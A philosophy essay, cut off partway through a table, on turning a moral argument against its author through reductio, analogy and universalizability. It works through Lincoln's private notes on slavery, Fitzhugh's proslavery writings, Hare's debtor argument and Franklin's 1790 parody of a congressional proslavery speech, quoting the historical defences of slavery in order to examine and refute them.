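# Turning a moral argument against its author: reductio, analogy and the demand for a relevant difference

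## How the argument works

A person who defends treating some group badly usually gives a reason, and the reason tends to apply to more people than the speaker had in mind. A critic can reply that the same reason would permit the same treatment of another group, often the speaker's own. Philosophers call this reply a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving something false or unacceptable from it.

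Suppose a village is deciding who may vote on its budget. Alan says tenants should have no vote, because people who pay no property tax have no stake in how the village spends it. Ruth points out that Alan's daughter owns the house he lives in and pays the tax on it. If his reason is good, he should lose his vote as well.

Ruth's reply challenges the general rule behind Alan's remark, that nobody who pays no property tax should vote on the budget. It does not defend tenants. Alan's rule is a justifying principle, which is a rule that a person offers, or must be assuming, in order to defend a particular treatment. In *Doing Practical Ethics*, Swartwood and Stoner (2021) distinguish principles, which cover a range of cases, from moral judgements, which concern a single case. Their standard form for an argument from principle has two premises, that cases of type A have a certain moral status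 and that the case at hand is of type A. Speakers often leave one premise unsaid, so the critic has to fill it in and can get it wrong. If Alan meant only people who have never paid the tax, and he himself paid it for forty years, Ruth has refuted a rule that he did not hold.

A reversal takes the principle a person uses to justify something and applies it to that person or their own group. Abraham Lincoln wrote several in his private notes on slavery. The same logic works with any group whose mistreatment the person would object to, but people object most reliably when the group is their own.

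Ruth could also have argued by analogy, which in ethics means asking people to treat relevantly similar cases in relevantly similar ways. In *Analogical Arguments in Ethics and Law*, Shecaira (2013) defends a repaired version of the philosopher Bruce Waller's four-step account of such arguments. Ruth and Alan agree that Alan should keep his vote, so she would begin with that case. She would then look for the most plausible reason for it, perhaps that everyone who has to live with the village's decisions should have a say in them. That reason also covers tenants, so consistency requires Alan to give them a vote. The step from the agreed case to the reason is not a deduction, and another reason might also fit the case. Govier, in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, doubts that the comparison needs a general principle. She thinks people can reason from the specific similarities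 and differences between two cases. A critic can also make a parity argument by claiming that two whole arguments share a structure, so either both succeed or both fail. The logicians Woods and Hudak worked out a theory of parity arguments.

If Ruth's reductio succeeds, it defeats Alan's reason for excluding tenants, but there may be a better reason to exclude them. Only her analogy, if it holds, leads to a conclusion about tenants.

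Both rely on universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgement about one case hold for every case alike in its relevant features. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, looked for an exact statement of this requirement. He found the Golden Rule too loose, because a person might want someone else's help in doing wrong and be willing to return it. Two people, A and B, may also differ in ways that make it right for A to treat B in a way that it would be wrong for B to treat A. Sidgwick thought a negative principle self-evident: if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B in that way merely because they are two different individuals. There has to be a difference in their natures or circumstances "which can be stated as a reasonable ground for difference of treatment". A relevant difference in this sense is one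 that explains why two cases deserve different treatment.

Sidgwick wrote that, strictly, the principle only puts the burden of proof on the man who treats others in a way he would complain of himself. Alan therefore has to show Ruth a relevant difference, and there may be one. Elsewhere in the book, Sidgwick adds that passing the test does not make an act right. Nearly all conscientious people could will that everyone act on their maxims, yet they still disagree about what to do, so some of them must be mistaken. If Alan willingly gives up his own vote, he is consistent, but he may still be wrong about the tenants.

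### Three claims that cannot all be true

The best-known reductios come from mathematics, and they are stronger than any Ruth can offer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, includes the Greek proof that the diagonal of a square and its side have no common measure. Suppose they do, so that the diagonal is n units long and the side m units, where n and m are whole numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. Pythagoras's theorem gives n² = 2m², so n² is even, and n must be even too, say n = 2k. Then 4k² = 2m², which means that m² = 2k² and m is even as well. Both numbers are therefore divisible by 2, which contradicts the assumption that they have no common divisor. This contradiction is enough to reject the supposition, without relying on any further belief.

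Rescher counts this as the strictest form of reductio. In looser forms the argument ends in a plain falsehood, or only in something implausible or anomalous, and ethical reductios are nearly always of these looser kinds. "Alan should lose his vote" follows from Alan's principle and conflicts only with a separate belief, that he ought to keep his vote, so the argument is exactly as strong as that belief. *What Makes The Reductio Ad Absurdum An Important Tool For Rationality?* (1998), a conference paper, also argues that philosophical reductios in general are conditional on an assumption from outside the thesis under attack, namely that the absurd result is false.

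One of Rescher's legal examples illustrates an outside assumption. A man's will leaves his sister any three of the valuables in his estate and leaves his daughter the rest. The estate consists of a house, a bank account of $30,000, a share in the family business and several pieces of costume jewellery. The sister claims the house, a bracelet and a necklace. Rescher imagines a judge refusing her claim because the same reading of the will would have let her take the house, the money and the business share, and so disinherit the daughter. A will that allowed this would not be contradictory, so the judge is relying on a belief about what the dead man wanted.

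Because the outside belief does so much of the work, it is clearer to write it down beside the others. Let F be a feature, T a way of treating someone, and B the person or group that the critic brings up. The argument then consists of three claims:

1. The principle: it is permissible to treat any being with feature F in way T.
2. The application: B has F, and nothing relevant exempts B.
3. The verdict: it is wrong to treat B in way T.

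In the village, F is paying no property tax, T is refusing someone a vote on the budget, and B is Alan. The application has a second half because few people state a principle with all its exceptions in place. Any two of these claims imply that the remaining one is false. Alan therefore has three replies open to him, and unless Ruth has made a slip in her logic there is no fourth:

- He can drop the principle.
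- He can find a relevant difference between himself and the tenants, and so deny the application.
- He can accept the conclusion, which means keeping the principle and granting the result that Ruth called absurd.

If Alan drops the principle, he loses his reason for excluding tenants, but he need not change his mind about excluding them, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. He may offer a different reason later, and Ruth would then have to answer that one too.

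The search for a difference can go on for a long time. Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, followed the exchange through several rounds. He started from the thesis of the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare that a moral judgement always needs the support of some universal principle that the speaker accepts. Bennett's speaker condemns an action because it was A. The critic describes another action that was also A but that the speaker does not condemn. The speaker answers that he should have said "A and B", since the new action was not B, and the critic looks for another example. The moves are the same as in Alan's case, although Alan permits an action rather than condemning one. Bennett points out that the speaker never has to lose, because at each round he can condemn the new action as well or add a feature to his principle. Bennett rules out a principle that lists every feature of the original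 case, but a principle can stop short of that and still be so detailed that it will never apply to anything else.

The critic can make the judgement harder to maintain by pressing the speaker for a relevant difference. Eventually the speaker may have to name a feature that he is ashamed to call relevant, or that he does not honestly believe to be relevant. Bennett's example is skin colour. An honest speaker who can find no better difference will withdraw his judgement, even though nobody has shown it to be false. *Directly Plausible Principles* (Nye 2015) proposes testing a difference by spelling out what it consists of. Nye imagines a slaveholder who is at first content to say that race matters. Nye answers that race by itself is no more than superficial traits, such as skin colour and hair texture, that come with a person's area of ancestry. He expects that the slaveholder, faced with this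 description, would start fumbling for some other ground. Ad hoc restrictions remain a problem, because an exception that someone adds to a principle only to escape a counterexample may look from outside exactly like an honest correction.

Critics tend to forget that someone can reply by accepting the conclusion, which uses the same logic as the criticism. Modus ponens infers B from "if A then B" and A. Modus tollens infers not-A from "if A then B" and not-B. The names are Latin for the method of affirming and the method of denying, as the textbook chapter *Evaluating Deductive Logic* explains. Philosophers have a proverb that one person's modus ponens is another person's modus tollens. For example, Ruth and Alan can agree that if his principle is correct, he should lose his vote. Ruth reasons that he should not lose it, so the principle is wrong. Alan can hold on to the principle and conclude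 that he should lose his vote.

Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, calls the phenomenon "the bane of philosophy". The logical form favours neither side, because one can always rewrite "if A then B" as "if not-B then not-A", which swaps the two reasoners' patterns. The problem is for an onlooker with no opinion about A or B, who hears two valid arguments and has no ground for choosing between them. According to Williamson, mathematicians mostly avoid this problem because they can prove their premises from axioms that everyone accepts.

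Even in mathematics, a strange result may be a refutation or a discovery, and its strangeness alone does not settle which. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If x² = 2 has a solution among the fractions, then some whole number is both even and odd, so mathematicians conclude that there is no such fraction. If x² = −1 has a solution, then some number is neither positive, negative nor zero. That sounds about as bad, but mathematicians kept the number and named it i.

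Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people ought to give far more than they do to famine relief, starting from the claim that a man who can save a drowning child by muddying his suit ought to do it. Harman (2015), in *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?*, observes that a reader may accept the link between the two cases but conclude that, since we have no duty to give away so much money, the man has no duty to save the child. Few people would say this about the child, but the same reasoning is easy where feelings are weaker. Someone who learns that his reasons against eating dogs apply equally to pigs can give up pork or decide that there is nothing wrong with eating dogs. Restoring consistency by treating the better-treated group worse is called levelling down, and the demand for consistency allows it.

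### Deciding which claim to give up

If logic allows three possible responses, the choice among them has to depend on how well supported each claim is. In *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer says that when two valid arguments each start from the denial of the other's conclusion, the better one has premises that are more plausible to begin with. He thinks the claim that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain is far more obvious than the claim that nothing could be intrinsically motivating, so he will not reject the first on the basis of the second.

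McPherson's *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (2009) examines the habit of rejecting an argument because one is surer that its conclusion is false than that its premises are true. The habit is named after G. E. Moore, who told sceptics that he was more certain of knowing that something was a pencil than of any assumption in their argument. McPherson objects that confidence can come from wishful thinking, so believing whatever one feels surest of would be a bad rule. Confidence is still some evidence, because sensible people tend to feel surer where their evidence is better. He gives the example of two diners who add up a bill and get different totals. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can accept that person's total without checking the sum. Besides confidence, he suggests considering whether people with no philosophical training hold the surprising view,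 how much else we would have to stop believing if we adopted it, which claim fits better with our clearest examples of knowledge, and whether some explanation of the common-sense belief would undermine it. He concludes that these considerations support Moore's claims about hands and pencils much better than they support common-sense morality.

This creates a difficulty for reversal. Critics aim at the speaker's own group because he will be sure of the verdict there, but self-interest is also the readiest explanation for his certainty. Alan's conviction that he should be allowed to vote is weak evidence that he should. Ruth's argument is stronger if other people share the verdict, including some who would gain from excluding him. Sidgwick recognized the same weakness. Because strong desire warps the conscience, he recommended asking whether any similar person ought to do what one proposes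 to do.

Verdicts about cases can also be less stable than they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites work by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which even professional philosophers judged hypothetical cases differently depending on the order in which they saw them. Nye would go further and never reject a principle merely because it conflicts with an intuition about a case. He thinks a case can suggest a principle or clarify what it implies, but that the principle must then be judged by its own plausibility, compared with that of its rivals. Harman does not think general claims have this advantage over verdicts about cases, since she expects that people disagree about general claims too and can be just as unsure what to make of them.

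Ruth's argument can succeed on either view here. Nye protects principles that still seem true after careful clarification, and "people who pay no property tax may have no say in the budget" does not look like one of them. Ruth's example helps clarify what that principle means. The disagreement between Nye and Harman matters much more when the principle is attractive on its own and the verdict is the only thing against it.

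### An example with numbers

A small calculation shows how doubt shifts among the three claims. Someone who has not yet noticed that they conflict might give the principle a probability of 0.6, the application 0.9 and the verdict 0.99. For illustration, we can treat the claims as independent, meaning that learning that one is true would not change the probability of the others. The probability that all three are true is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.5346, and the probability that at least one is false is 0.4654.

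Now the person learns that the three claims cannot all be true. To condition on this, we remove the 0.5346 probability that they are all true and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The principle had a probability of 0.6, which included that 0.5346, so its new probability is (0.6 − 0.5346) / 0.4654, or about 0.14. The same calculation gives about 0.79 for the application and about 0.98 for the verdict. The principle is now probably false, though it seemed more likely true than false before, and the probability of the verdict has hardly changed.

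Other starting values bring down a different claim:

| Starting view | Principle | Application | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful about the principle | 0.60 → 0.14 | 0.90 → 0.79 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| Suspects a relevant difference | 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.60 → 0.08 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| Unsure that the result is wrong | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.18 |

Conditioning multiplies each claim's probability of being false by the same number, which in the top row is 1 / 0.4654, or about 2.15. The doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01 become roughly 0.86, 0.21 and 0.02. The claim that was most doubtful beforehand loses the most probability, so two people can hear the same argument, update in the same way, and abandon different claims.

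Independence is unrealistic, because anyone who believes the principle is probably less sure of the verdict for that reason. In the top row, this makes only a limited difference. However the claims depend on one another, the probability that at least one is false must lie between 0.4, the largest single doubt, and 0.51, the sum of all three. The principle therefore ends up somewhere between 0 and 0.22. A more serious worry is that conditioning only rescales the starting probabilities. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues for a different kind of update when we learn that something is true and, in the process, change our views about how it is true. Moral arguments often change our views in this way. While Ruth is speaking, Alan may think of a difference that had never occurred to him, in which case his starting probability for the application was the wrong one to rescale.

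### The charge of hypocrisy

Showing that Alan is a hypocrite would not refute his principle, since a person can hold a correct principle and fail to live by it. Ruth's argument can easily sound like a charge of hypocrisy, and that charge may be fair, because Alan votes and pays no tax, but would deny the vote to others who pay none.

Changing the facts about the speaker separates the two objections. Suppose Carol, who owns her house and pays the full tax, had made the proposal. Nobody could call her a hypocrite, but her principle would still take away Alan's vote. Or suppose Alan stops voting. He is no longer a hypocrite, but Ruth, and anyone else who thinks he ought to have a vote, still has the same objection to his principle.

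Bennett warns critics against the charge of dishonesty for a further reason. A person can sincerely accept a principle and still struggle to put it into words, and a counterexample may help him find the right ones. His reply, "What I really meant was...", can therefore be sincere even though it sounds like an evasion. A speaker who loses the argument in front of an audience need not have concealed anything either. Bennett describes someone who condemns a socialist government's action and believes he can do so from principles all his listeners share. Under questioning, he finds that he needs peculiarly conservative ones. He may hold those principles openly and with a clear conscience, but he can no longer keep his judgement without losing the listeners who reject them.

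## Lincoln's notes on slavery, and the slaveholder who accepts the result

In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, a single handwritten page, Lincoln argues with an imaginary defender of slavery. His secretaries, John Nicolay and John Hay, tentatively dated it 1 July 1854, and later editors have kept that date without finding evidence for it. Lincoln almost certainly wrote the page after Congress passed the Kansas-Nebraska Act at the end of May 1854. The Act opened western territories to slavery where an earlier compromise had forbidden it, and this brought Lincoln back into politics.

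Lincoln begins by asking why, if A can prove that he may enslave B, B can't "snatch the same argument" and prove that he may enslave A. A defender of slavery answers that A is white and B is black. Lincoln takes this to mean that lighter people may enslave darker ones, and warns the defender that he must then be a slave to the first person he meets with fairer skin than his own. The defender then says that whites are intellectually superior to blacks. Lincoln replies that by this rule the defender must be a slave to the first man he meets with a better intellect than his own. Finally, the defender says that it is a question of interest, and that anyone who can make it his interest to enslave another has the right to do so. Lincoln answers that if the other man can make it his interest, he has the right to enslave the defender.

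The rules about colour and intellect both rank people. Suppose that no two people in a town of 1,000 have exactly the same shade of skin. Under the colour rule, the fairest person may enslave the other 999, and any of the 99 fairest people may enslave the person in hundredth place. A slaveholder is safe from enslavement only if he is the fairest person in town, and only until someone fairer moves in. The intellect rule works the same way but ranks people differently, so a man near the top of one ranking may be far down the other.

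Neither ranking lets B turn A's own argument against him, as Lincoln's opening question suggests he could. If A is lighter than B, only a third person, lighter than A, can use the colour rule against A. The interest rule does let B answer A directly, because each could profit from owning the other. If having a right to enslave someone means only that it isn't wrong to try, the rule permits a fight and the stronger man wins. If it means that the other person has a duty to submit, then A and B each have a duty to submit to the other, which makes no sense.

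All three replies rely on the verdict that it would be wrong to enslave the defender. He will agree, but self-interest could explain why. Lincoln partly answers this worry in another undated page, the *Fragment of a Speech on Slavery*. He writes that an ant will defend the crumb it has dragged home against any robber, and that even the most ignorant slave constantly knows that he is wronged. People mistake the matter only "in a plainly selfish way". Slaves and masters are still each judging their own case, so their agreement proves less than Lincoln would like. But because both groups agree, a slaveholder cannot dismiss the verdict as the prejudice of one side.

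### A rule that never reaches its author

The defender gave up on colour too quickly. He could have said that his rule was always that whites may enslave blacks, not that lighter people may enslave darker ones. Lincoln's reply would then fail, because the rule would give a white man with fairer skin no right to enslave him.

This rule only restates the practice, so it doesn't explain why whites may enslave blacks. If the defender tries to explain why colour matters, he has to mention something else, such as intelligence or the good of the slaves, and that may apply to other people too. He could appeal to the average intelligence of whole races, but he would then need a reason for treating each person according to the average of a group.

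So any reason general enough to justify slavery can also apply to the slaveholder. If he narrows the reason to exclude himself, it no longer explains why slavery is permissible.

The first half needs some care, because many good rules do not apply to the people who state them. A judge who has never stolen anything can hold that courts may imprison burglars. The rule does not apply to her, but it has a rationale, since burglary harms people and prison may discourage it. She would also accept being imprisoned under it if she became a burglar. The fair question is therefore what the slaveholder would accept if he came to have the feature he cites as a reason for slavery.

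A threshold rule looks more like the judge's. Suppose the slaveholder says that people may enslave anyone below a certain level of intellect, which he sets well below his own. This rule doesn't allow cleverer people to enslave him, so Lincoln's reply to the intellect rule no longer works. The rule also resembles distinctions people already make. We give guardians authority over people who cannot manage their own affairs, and many people defend the human treatment of animals by pointing to a difference in intellect.

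But a threshold would not justify the slavery that the man wants to defend. American slavery was based on race and descent, not intellect. If he applied his rule consistently, he would have to free every slave above the line and allow the enslavement of every white person below it. Those white people might include some of his relatives, and would include him if a stroke damaged his mind badly enough.

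It also does not follow from a person's weak intellect that someone else has a right to that person's labour. In *Fragment of Notes on Pro-slavery Theology*, Lincoln supposes for the sake of argument that Black people have received less from nature than whites, and asks why that should be a reason to take away any of the little they have. Slavery breaks the Christian rule of giving to the needy by taking from them. Comparing slavery to guardianship does not help an owner who keeps the proceeds of the slave's labour, because a guardian is supposed to act for the ward's benefit.

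Someone would also have to decide who falls below the line. In the same notes Lincoln imagines the Rev. Dr Frederick Ross, who published *Slavery Ordained of God* in 1857, considering whether God wants his slave to go free. Meanwhile Ross sits in the shade with gloves on his hands and eats bread that the slave is earning in the sun. If he decides for freedom, he will have to go out and earn his own bread. Lincoln asks whether Ross will show the "perfect impartiality" that such a decision needs. Owners who applied an intelligence test to their own slaves would have the same conflict of interest.

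They would also have helped determine the results. In his fragment about the ant, Lincoln recalls that older governments thought some men too ignorant and vicious to share in power. "Possibly so," he answers, but their system would always keep those men that way. He was writing about government, but the point is stronger against slavery, because several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read.

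### George Fitzhugh's defence of slavery for whites

A few writers accepted that the argument for slavery also justified enslaving white people. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer who owned few slaves, thought his fellow Southerners were defending slavery badly. They admitted that slavery in general was wrong, made an exception for the enslavement of Black people, and appealed to the Bible and to history. In *Cannibals all! or, Slaves without masters* (1857), Fitzhugh pointed out that both supported enslaving whites too. If white slavery is morally wrong, he wrote, "the Bible cannot be true".

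An abolitionist who was sure that white slavery is wrong could have used the same argument to conclude that scripture and custom are poor guides on slavery. Fitzhugh trusted those authorities more than the judgment that white slavery is wrong, so he concluded that Southerners had to defend slavery "in the abstract", whatever the race of the slave.

Fitzhugh's case for doing so rested on a comparison with wage labour. He argued that employers take a larger share of what free workers produce than masters take from slaves, and then leave the workers to support their families on the rest. Slaves, in his view, at least have someone with a duty to look after them. He also believed that nature forms a few people to command and many to obey. He estimated that about nineteen people in twenty have "a natural and inalienable right to be slaves", by which he meant a right to protection from guardians,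 trustees, husbands or masters. In the town of 1,000 people, 50 would be fit for liberty. Most of the other 950 would be women and children, but if grown men make up a quarter of the population, Fitzhugh thought that four out of five of them also needed someone set over them.

Fitzhugh had already published a milder-sounding book with much the same message, *Sociology for the South* (1854). Grammer's encyclopedia article of the same title quotes the book's answer to Thomas Jefferson, who had denied that most people are born with saddles on their backs and a favoured few booted and spurred to ride them. Fitzhugh said that this picture was nearer the truth than equal rights, and that "the riding does them good". Most defenders of slavery did not want him as an ally. The editor of *Cotton Is King*, a thick proslavery anthology of 1860, left him out, and Grammer explains that people considered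 his views needlessly eccentric and extreme.

Fitzhugh did not accept the whole result. He thought freedom would remain a blessing for white Americans while unsettled land was plentiful, and that master and slave should usually be of different races. He held that almost all Black people needed masters, but that among whites only the women, the children and "the very weak, poor, and ignorant" needed anything similar. In the chapters where he argues this, he never suggests that he might be one of the nineteen.

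Lincoln answered the claim that slavery is good for slaves by writing that it is the only good thing that "no man ever seeks the good of, for himself". Fitzhugh came close to conceding this when he reported that many nations had allowed their own citizens to become slaves to one another and that few had taken advantage of it. He inferred that slaves should be of a different descent from their masters. The more obvious inference is that people who can choose do not want to be slaves. Fitzhugh could reply that those who most need a master are the least able to see it, as children may not see their need for a parent. But then the only evidence left that slavery benefits slaves is their masters' opinion, and Lincoln's picture of Dr Ross shows why that is poor evidence.

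Lincoln read arguments like Fitzhugh's in the *Richmond Enquirer*, a Virginia newspaper that Fitzhugh wrote for. According to a newspaper's *Report of Speech at Kalamazoo, Michigan, 27 August 1856*, Lincoln told his audience that Southern papers held that slaves were far better off than free workers in the North. He said they were wrong to suppose that a Northern labourer stays a labourer, because the man who worked for somebody else last year works for himself this year and will hire others next year. This was a hopeful answer about the facts, and it didn't address Fitzhugh's argument as it applied to a worker who never managed to leave his employer.

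By 1858 Lincoln was using the doctrine differently. He was running for the Senate in Illinois against Stephen Douglas, a Democrat who wanted to let settlers decide whether to allow slavery in their territories. Another *Fragment of a Speech on Slavery*, which Lincoln probably wrote that autumn, has gaps where he meant to read out passages from the *Enquirer* and the *New York Day-Book*, including one about poor white children. The editors of his papers think the missing passages probably came from articles defending slavery as natural and necessary regardless of race, since an Illinois newspaper printed extracts of that kind in October. Lincoln thought the writers wanted to replace the principle that all men are created equal with the right "of one class to enslave another".

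In his private notes, Lincoln had to work out for himself that the defender's rule could justify enslaving a white man. Now the newspapers were printing that conclusion, and he could read the passages aloud to white voters. Grammer adds that Lincoln also got one of his most famous ideas, that the nation could not endure half slave and half free, from one of Fitzhugh's unsigned editorials, though Fitzhugh expected the free half to give way.

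### Hare's debtor and the fanatic

Fitzhugh could recommend masters for nineteen people in twenty without much discomfort, because he did not expect to have one himself. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare constructed a version of the reversal that does not depend on what anyone expects. Lemasters goes through it in detail in *Hare on Universalizability*.

A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B is inclined to say, "I ought to put A into prison because he will not pay me." Hare's argument then runs as follows:

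1. Moral judgements are universalizable, so B must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who does not pay.
2. C is in that position towards B. B must therefore accept that C ought to imprison him.
3. Moral judgements are also prescriptive, which means that a person who sincerely agrees that somebody ought to do something also agrees to the command to do it. B must therefore accept "Let C put me into prison."
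4. B does not want to go to prison and cannot sincerely accept that command.
5. B must therefore give up the judgement that he ought to imprison A.

Hare thought that C could be imaginary, and that B's fear of what C might actually do was irrelevant. He also thought we should ask B what he says now about a case in which he is the debtor, rather than what he would say if he were the debtor. B could answer the second question by saying that those would be a debtor's opinions and not his.

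A man with fairer skin cannot use the rule "whites may enslave blacks" to enslave a white slaveholder, but Hare can still ask the slaveholder whether he agrees to being enslaved in a hypothetical case where his own skin is black. If the slaveholder says that the cases differ, Hare lets him count a feature as relevant only if he is prepared to count it when other people have it and he does not. If the slaveholder relies on a threshold rule, Hare can ask him the same question about a case in which the slaveholder falls below the line.

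Hare's argument only requires B to stop saying that he ought to imprison A. B can still say that it is morally indifferent whether he does, or decline to make any moral judgement. Slaveholders usually claimed only that they were permitted to own slaves, but even this weaker claim conflicts with another belief most of them held, that it would be wrong for anybody to enslave them. Someone who believes that cannot consistently accept a universal permission that covers his own case, real or imagined. This conflict does not depend on Hare's theory about commands.

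Hare called a person who accepts the command a fanatic. Such a person believes so firmly in imprisoning debtors that he agrees to go to prison himself, or he holds an ideal for which he would accept his own execution. In Hare's best-known example, a Nazi agrees that others should kill him and his family if they turn out to be Jewish. Hare thought such people were rare and that many of them would change their minds if they properly imagined the victim's situation, but he admitted that logic could not refute those who did not.

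A fanatic can be an ordinary person. Lemasters reports an example from Peter Singer, in which a man who believes people should support themselves buys a Mercedes while others starve. He passes Hare's test if he sincerely says that nobody should feed him if he were starving.

Fitzhugh does not fit the description of a fanatic very well. A fanatic agrees to something he admits is terrible for him, whereas Fitzhugh thought a good master would benefit the person who needed one. He could easily say, "If I am one of the nineteen, give me a master." To answer him, a critic has to turn to what slavery is like for slaves, who can testify to that better than he can.

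Hare later tried to answer the fanatic in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that if I fully understand what it is like to be in someone else's situation, with that person's desires, I must now have an equally strong desire about what should happen to me in that situation. Suppose a fanatic's wish to see a debtor in prison has a strength of 5, and the debtor's wish to stay out has a strength of 50. Once the fanatic fully understands the debtor, he has both wishes, and he will prefer to let the debtor stay out. When a decision affects many people, he has to add up all their desires, and he becomes a utilitarian who satisfies preferences as far as possible. If the fanatic's original wish had a strength of 60, Hare's method would favour prison. Hare accepted this, but he did not expect to meet anyone whose ideals outweighed everything that their victims wanted.

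The step from understanding a desire to having it is doubtful. A man who has given up smoking may remember exactly what the craving was like and still not want anyone to give him a cigarette if it returns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is unlikely to confirm that Hare's theory is logically valid.

### How much the demand for consistency can do

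Don Locke attacked the argument in 1968 by claiming that universalizability is trivial because it amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. Lemasters retells Locke's example of Nimrod Q. Poindexter, who says that he should rule because people named Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule. The principle is universal, since it applies to everyone of that name. Hare would object that a name is not morally relevant. Locke answers that this is a moral opinion, and that logic requires Nimrod to give a reason but not a good one.

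Locke also doubted that everyone can reverse roles in this way. A white South African under apartheid could not become a black South African, with a different history and different wishes, so Locke saw no sense in asking him to judge as if he had. Lemasters replies that Hare never asked for a complete exchange of identities. The man only has to say whether he agrees, as himself, to the same treatment in the other position. That seems right. People can write instructions for their own care in case they develop dementia without knowing what it will be like.

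Lemasters is less successful with the charge of triviality. He says that Hare offered individuals a way to test whether they can accept their own principles, and never promised that the principles which passed would be admirable. This is a fair account of Hare, but it concedes much of Locke's point. A slaveholder who says that whites may enslave blacks, and who sincerely agrees to be enslaved himself if he is black, has broken no rule of logic. To reject his principle, we have to judge that skin colour is no reason to enslave anyone, and that judgement does not follow from the demand for consistency.

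J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), separated three stages of universalization, each of which asks for more than the one before. They can be applied to slavery like this:

| Stage | What a person must set aside | Who could still defend slavery |
|---|---|---|
| First | Being this particular individual | A white man who says that whites may enslave blacks |
| Second | His own abilities, race and position in life | A fanatic who agrees to slavery for himself |
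| Third | His own tastes and ideals, at least as having any special authority | Almost nobody, because the slaves' aims count as well |

Locke's complaint is most convincing about the first stage. Nimrod passes that stage by using his name as a description, although he might not pass the second. The debtor argument belongs to the second stage, and Hare's later reply to the fanatic requires something like the third.

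Mackie thought the first stage had the best claim to be part of what moral words mean, and the third the weakest. He also pointed out that a fact about what words mean gives nobody a reason to act. Even if "ought" did include all three stages, a slaveholder could stop using the word and keep his slaves. Alasdair MacIntyre had made a related criticism of Hare, which Lemasters quotes: we may blame a man for being morally inconsistent, "but we do not find what he says meaningless". On this view, a person who insists on the test of changing places with the slave is making a moral demand of his own.

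### What Lincoln's refutation left open

Lincoln did not think his argument against slavery committed him to racial equality. In *Fourth Debate with Stephen Douglas, Charleston, Illinois, September 18, 1858*, he told the crowd that he had never been in favour of "the social and political equality of the white and black races". He opposed letting Black people vote, sit on juries, hold office or marry whites. He added that giving white people the superior position was no reason to deny Black people everything.

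Lincoln had made this distinction more exactly a month earlier at Ottawa, Illinois. In *Mr. Lincoln's Reply*, as the *Chicago Tribune* printed it, he granted that a Black man was not his equal in colour and might not be his equal in morals or intellect. But he called the man "the equal of every living man" in the right to keep and eat what he had earned by his own work, without anybody's permission.

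None of this contradicts the private notes. Lincoln argued there that intellectual superiority gives no one a right to enslave, without denying that whites were superior. A person can accept his argument while believing almost anything about intelligence, voting or marriage.

Lincoln still owed a reason for stopping where he did, especially since he counted Black people among the "men" whom the Declaration of Independence calls equal. He repeated both positions in October 1858 in *Fragment of Abraham Lincoln to James N. Brown*. At Charleston, he had argued that a physical difference would forever prevent the two races from living together as equals, so one of them had to hold the superior position. He said he was as much in favour as any other man of giving that position to the white race.

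A Black listener could have argued in the same way that, if one race must be on top, he favoured his own as much as any other man did. Anyone could use Lincoln's reason for preferring whites to prefer their own race, just as anyone could use the rule about interest that he had turned against the slaveholder.

Lincoln gave another reason in the Ottawa debate, according to the text at House Divided, a Civil War archive at Dickinson College. He said of the feeling against equality that a "universal feeling, whether well or ill-founded, cannot be safely disregarded". This reason concerns what a politician can safely attempt, and it is harder to turn against Lincoln because white voters could make it unsafe to ignore their feeling. But the feeling was universal only if one left out Black people, whose equality was in question.

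## Two parodies: Franklin on slavery and Taylor on the rights of women

Lincoln answered the reasons for slavery one at a time. More than sixty years earlier, Benjamin Franklin had answered a whole speech defending slavery with a parody in which an Algerian gives much the same reasons for enslaving Christians.

In February 1790 the first United States Congress received two antislavery petitions. One came from the Quakers, who wanted an end to the slave trade. The other came from the Pennsylvania Society for Promoting the Abolition of Slavery, whose president, Franklin, signed it at the age of 84. The society begged Congress to "step to the very verge of the power vested in you" against the traffic in human beings (the petition appears in Empire and American Religion's *Congressional debate over an anti-slavery petition*). Members from Georgia and South Carolina were furious, and James Jackson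 of Georgia spoke against the petitions several times.

Franklin's *On the Slave-Trade* is a letter to the *Federal Gazette*, dated 23 March 1790 and signed "Historicus". Historicus writes that Jackson's latest speech reminds him of one that Sidi Mehemet Ibrahim made about a hundred years before. Ibrahim, a member of the Divan, the ruling council of Algiers, was opposing a petition from a sect called the Erika, or Purists, to abolish piracy and slavery. Historicus says the speech is in "Martin's Account of his Consulship". Franklin had made this work up, but many people searched bookstores and libraries for it, according to his early biographer Dr Stuber.

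Corsairs from Algiers really did capture Christian ships and enslave the people on board, and in 1790 their captives included American sailors. Franklin's readers already believed that this was wrong.

### The two speeches side by side

The House of Representatives' *Slave Trade*, a record of the debate, includes Jackson's main speech, on 16 March, and *The North-Carolina Chronicle* reprinted more of it that June. He had raised some of his points in February, including the question about money transcribed in *The First Congress* (2008). William Loughton Smith of South Carolina followed him on 17 March with a long speech that Fisher's *On Slavery* calls the first major proslavery speech in Congress.

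| Subject | In Congress | In Franklin's Algiers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Jackson: fertile land lies uncultivated in a climate that northerners cannot survive. "Is it to remain a waste?" The country would also lose its rice trade and the revenue from it. | "Who in this hot Climate are to cultivate our Lands?" Land would become worthless, city rents would fall by half, and the government would lose its share of captured ships. |
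| Cost to owners | Jackson: do the people who want to free the slaves have the funds to pay for them? | "Is our Treasury sufficient? Will the Erika do it? Can they do it?" |
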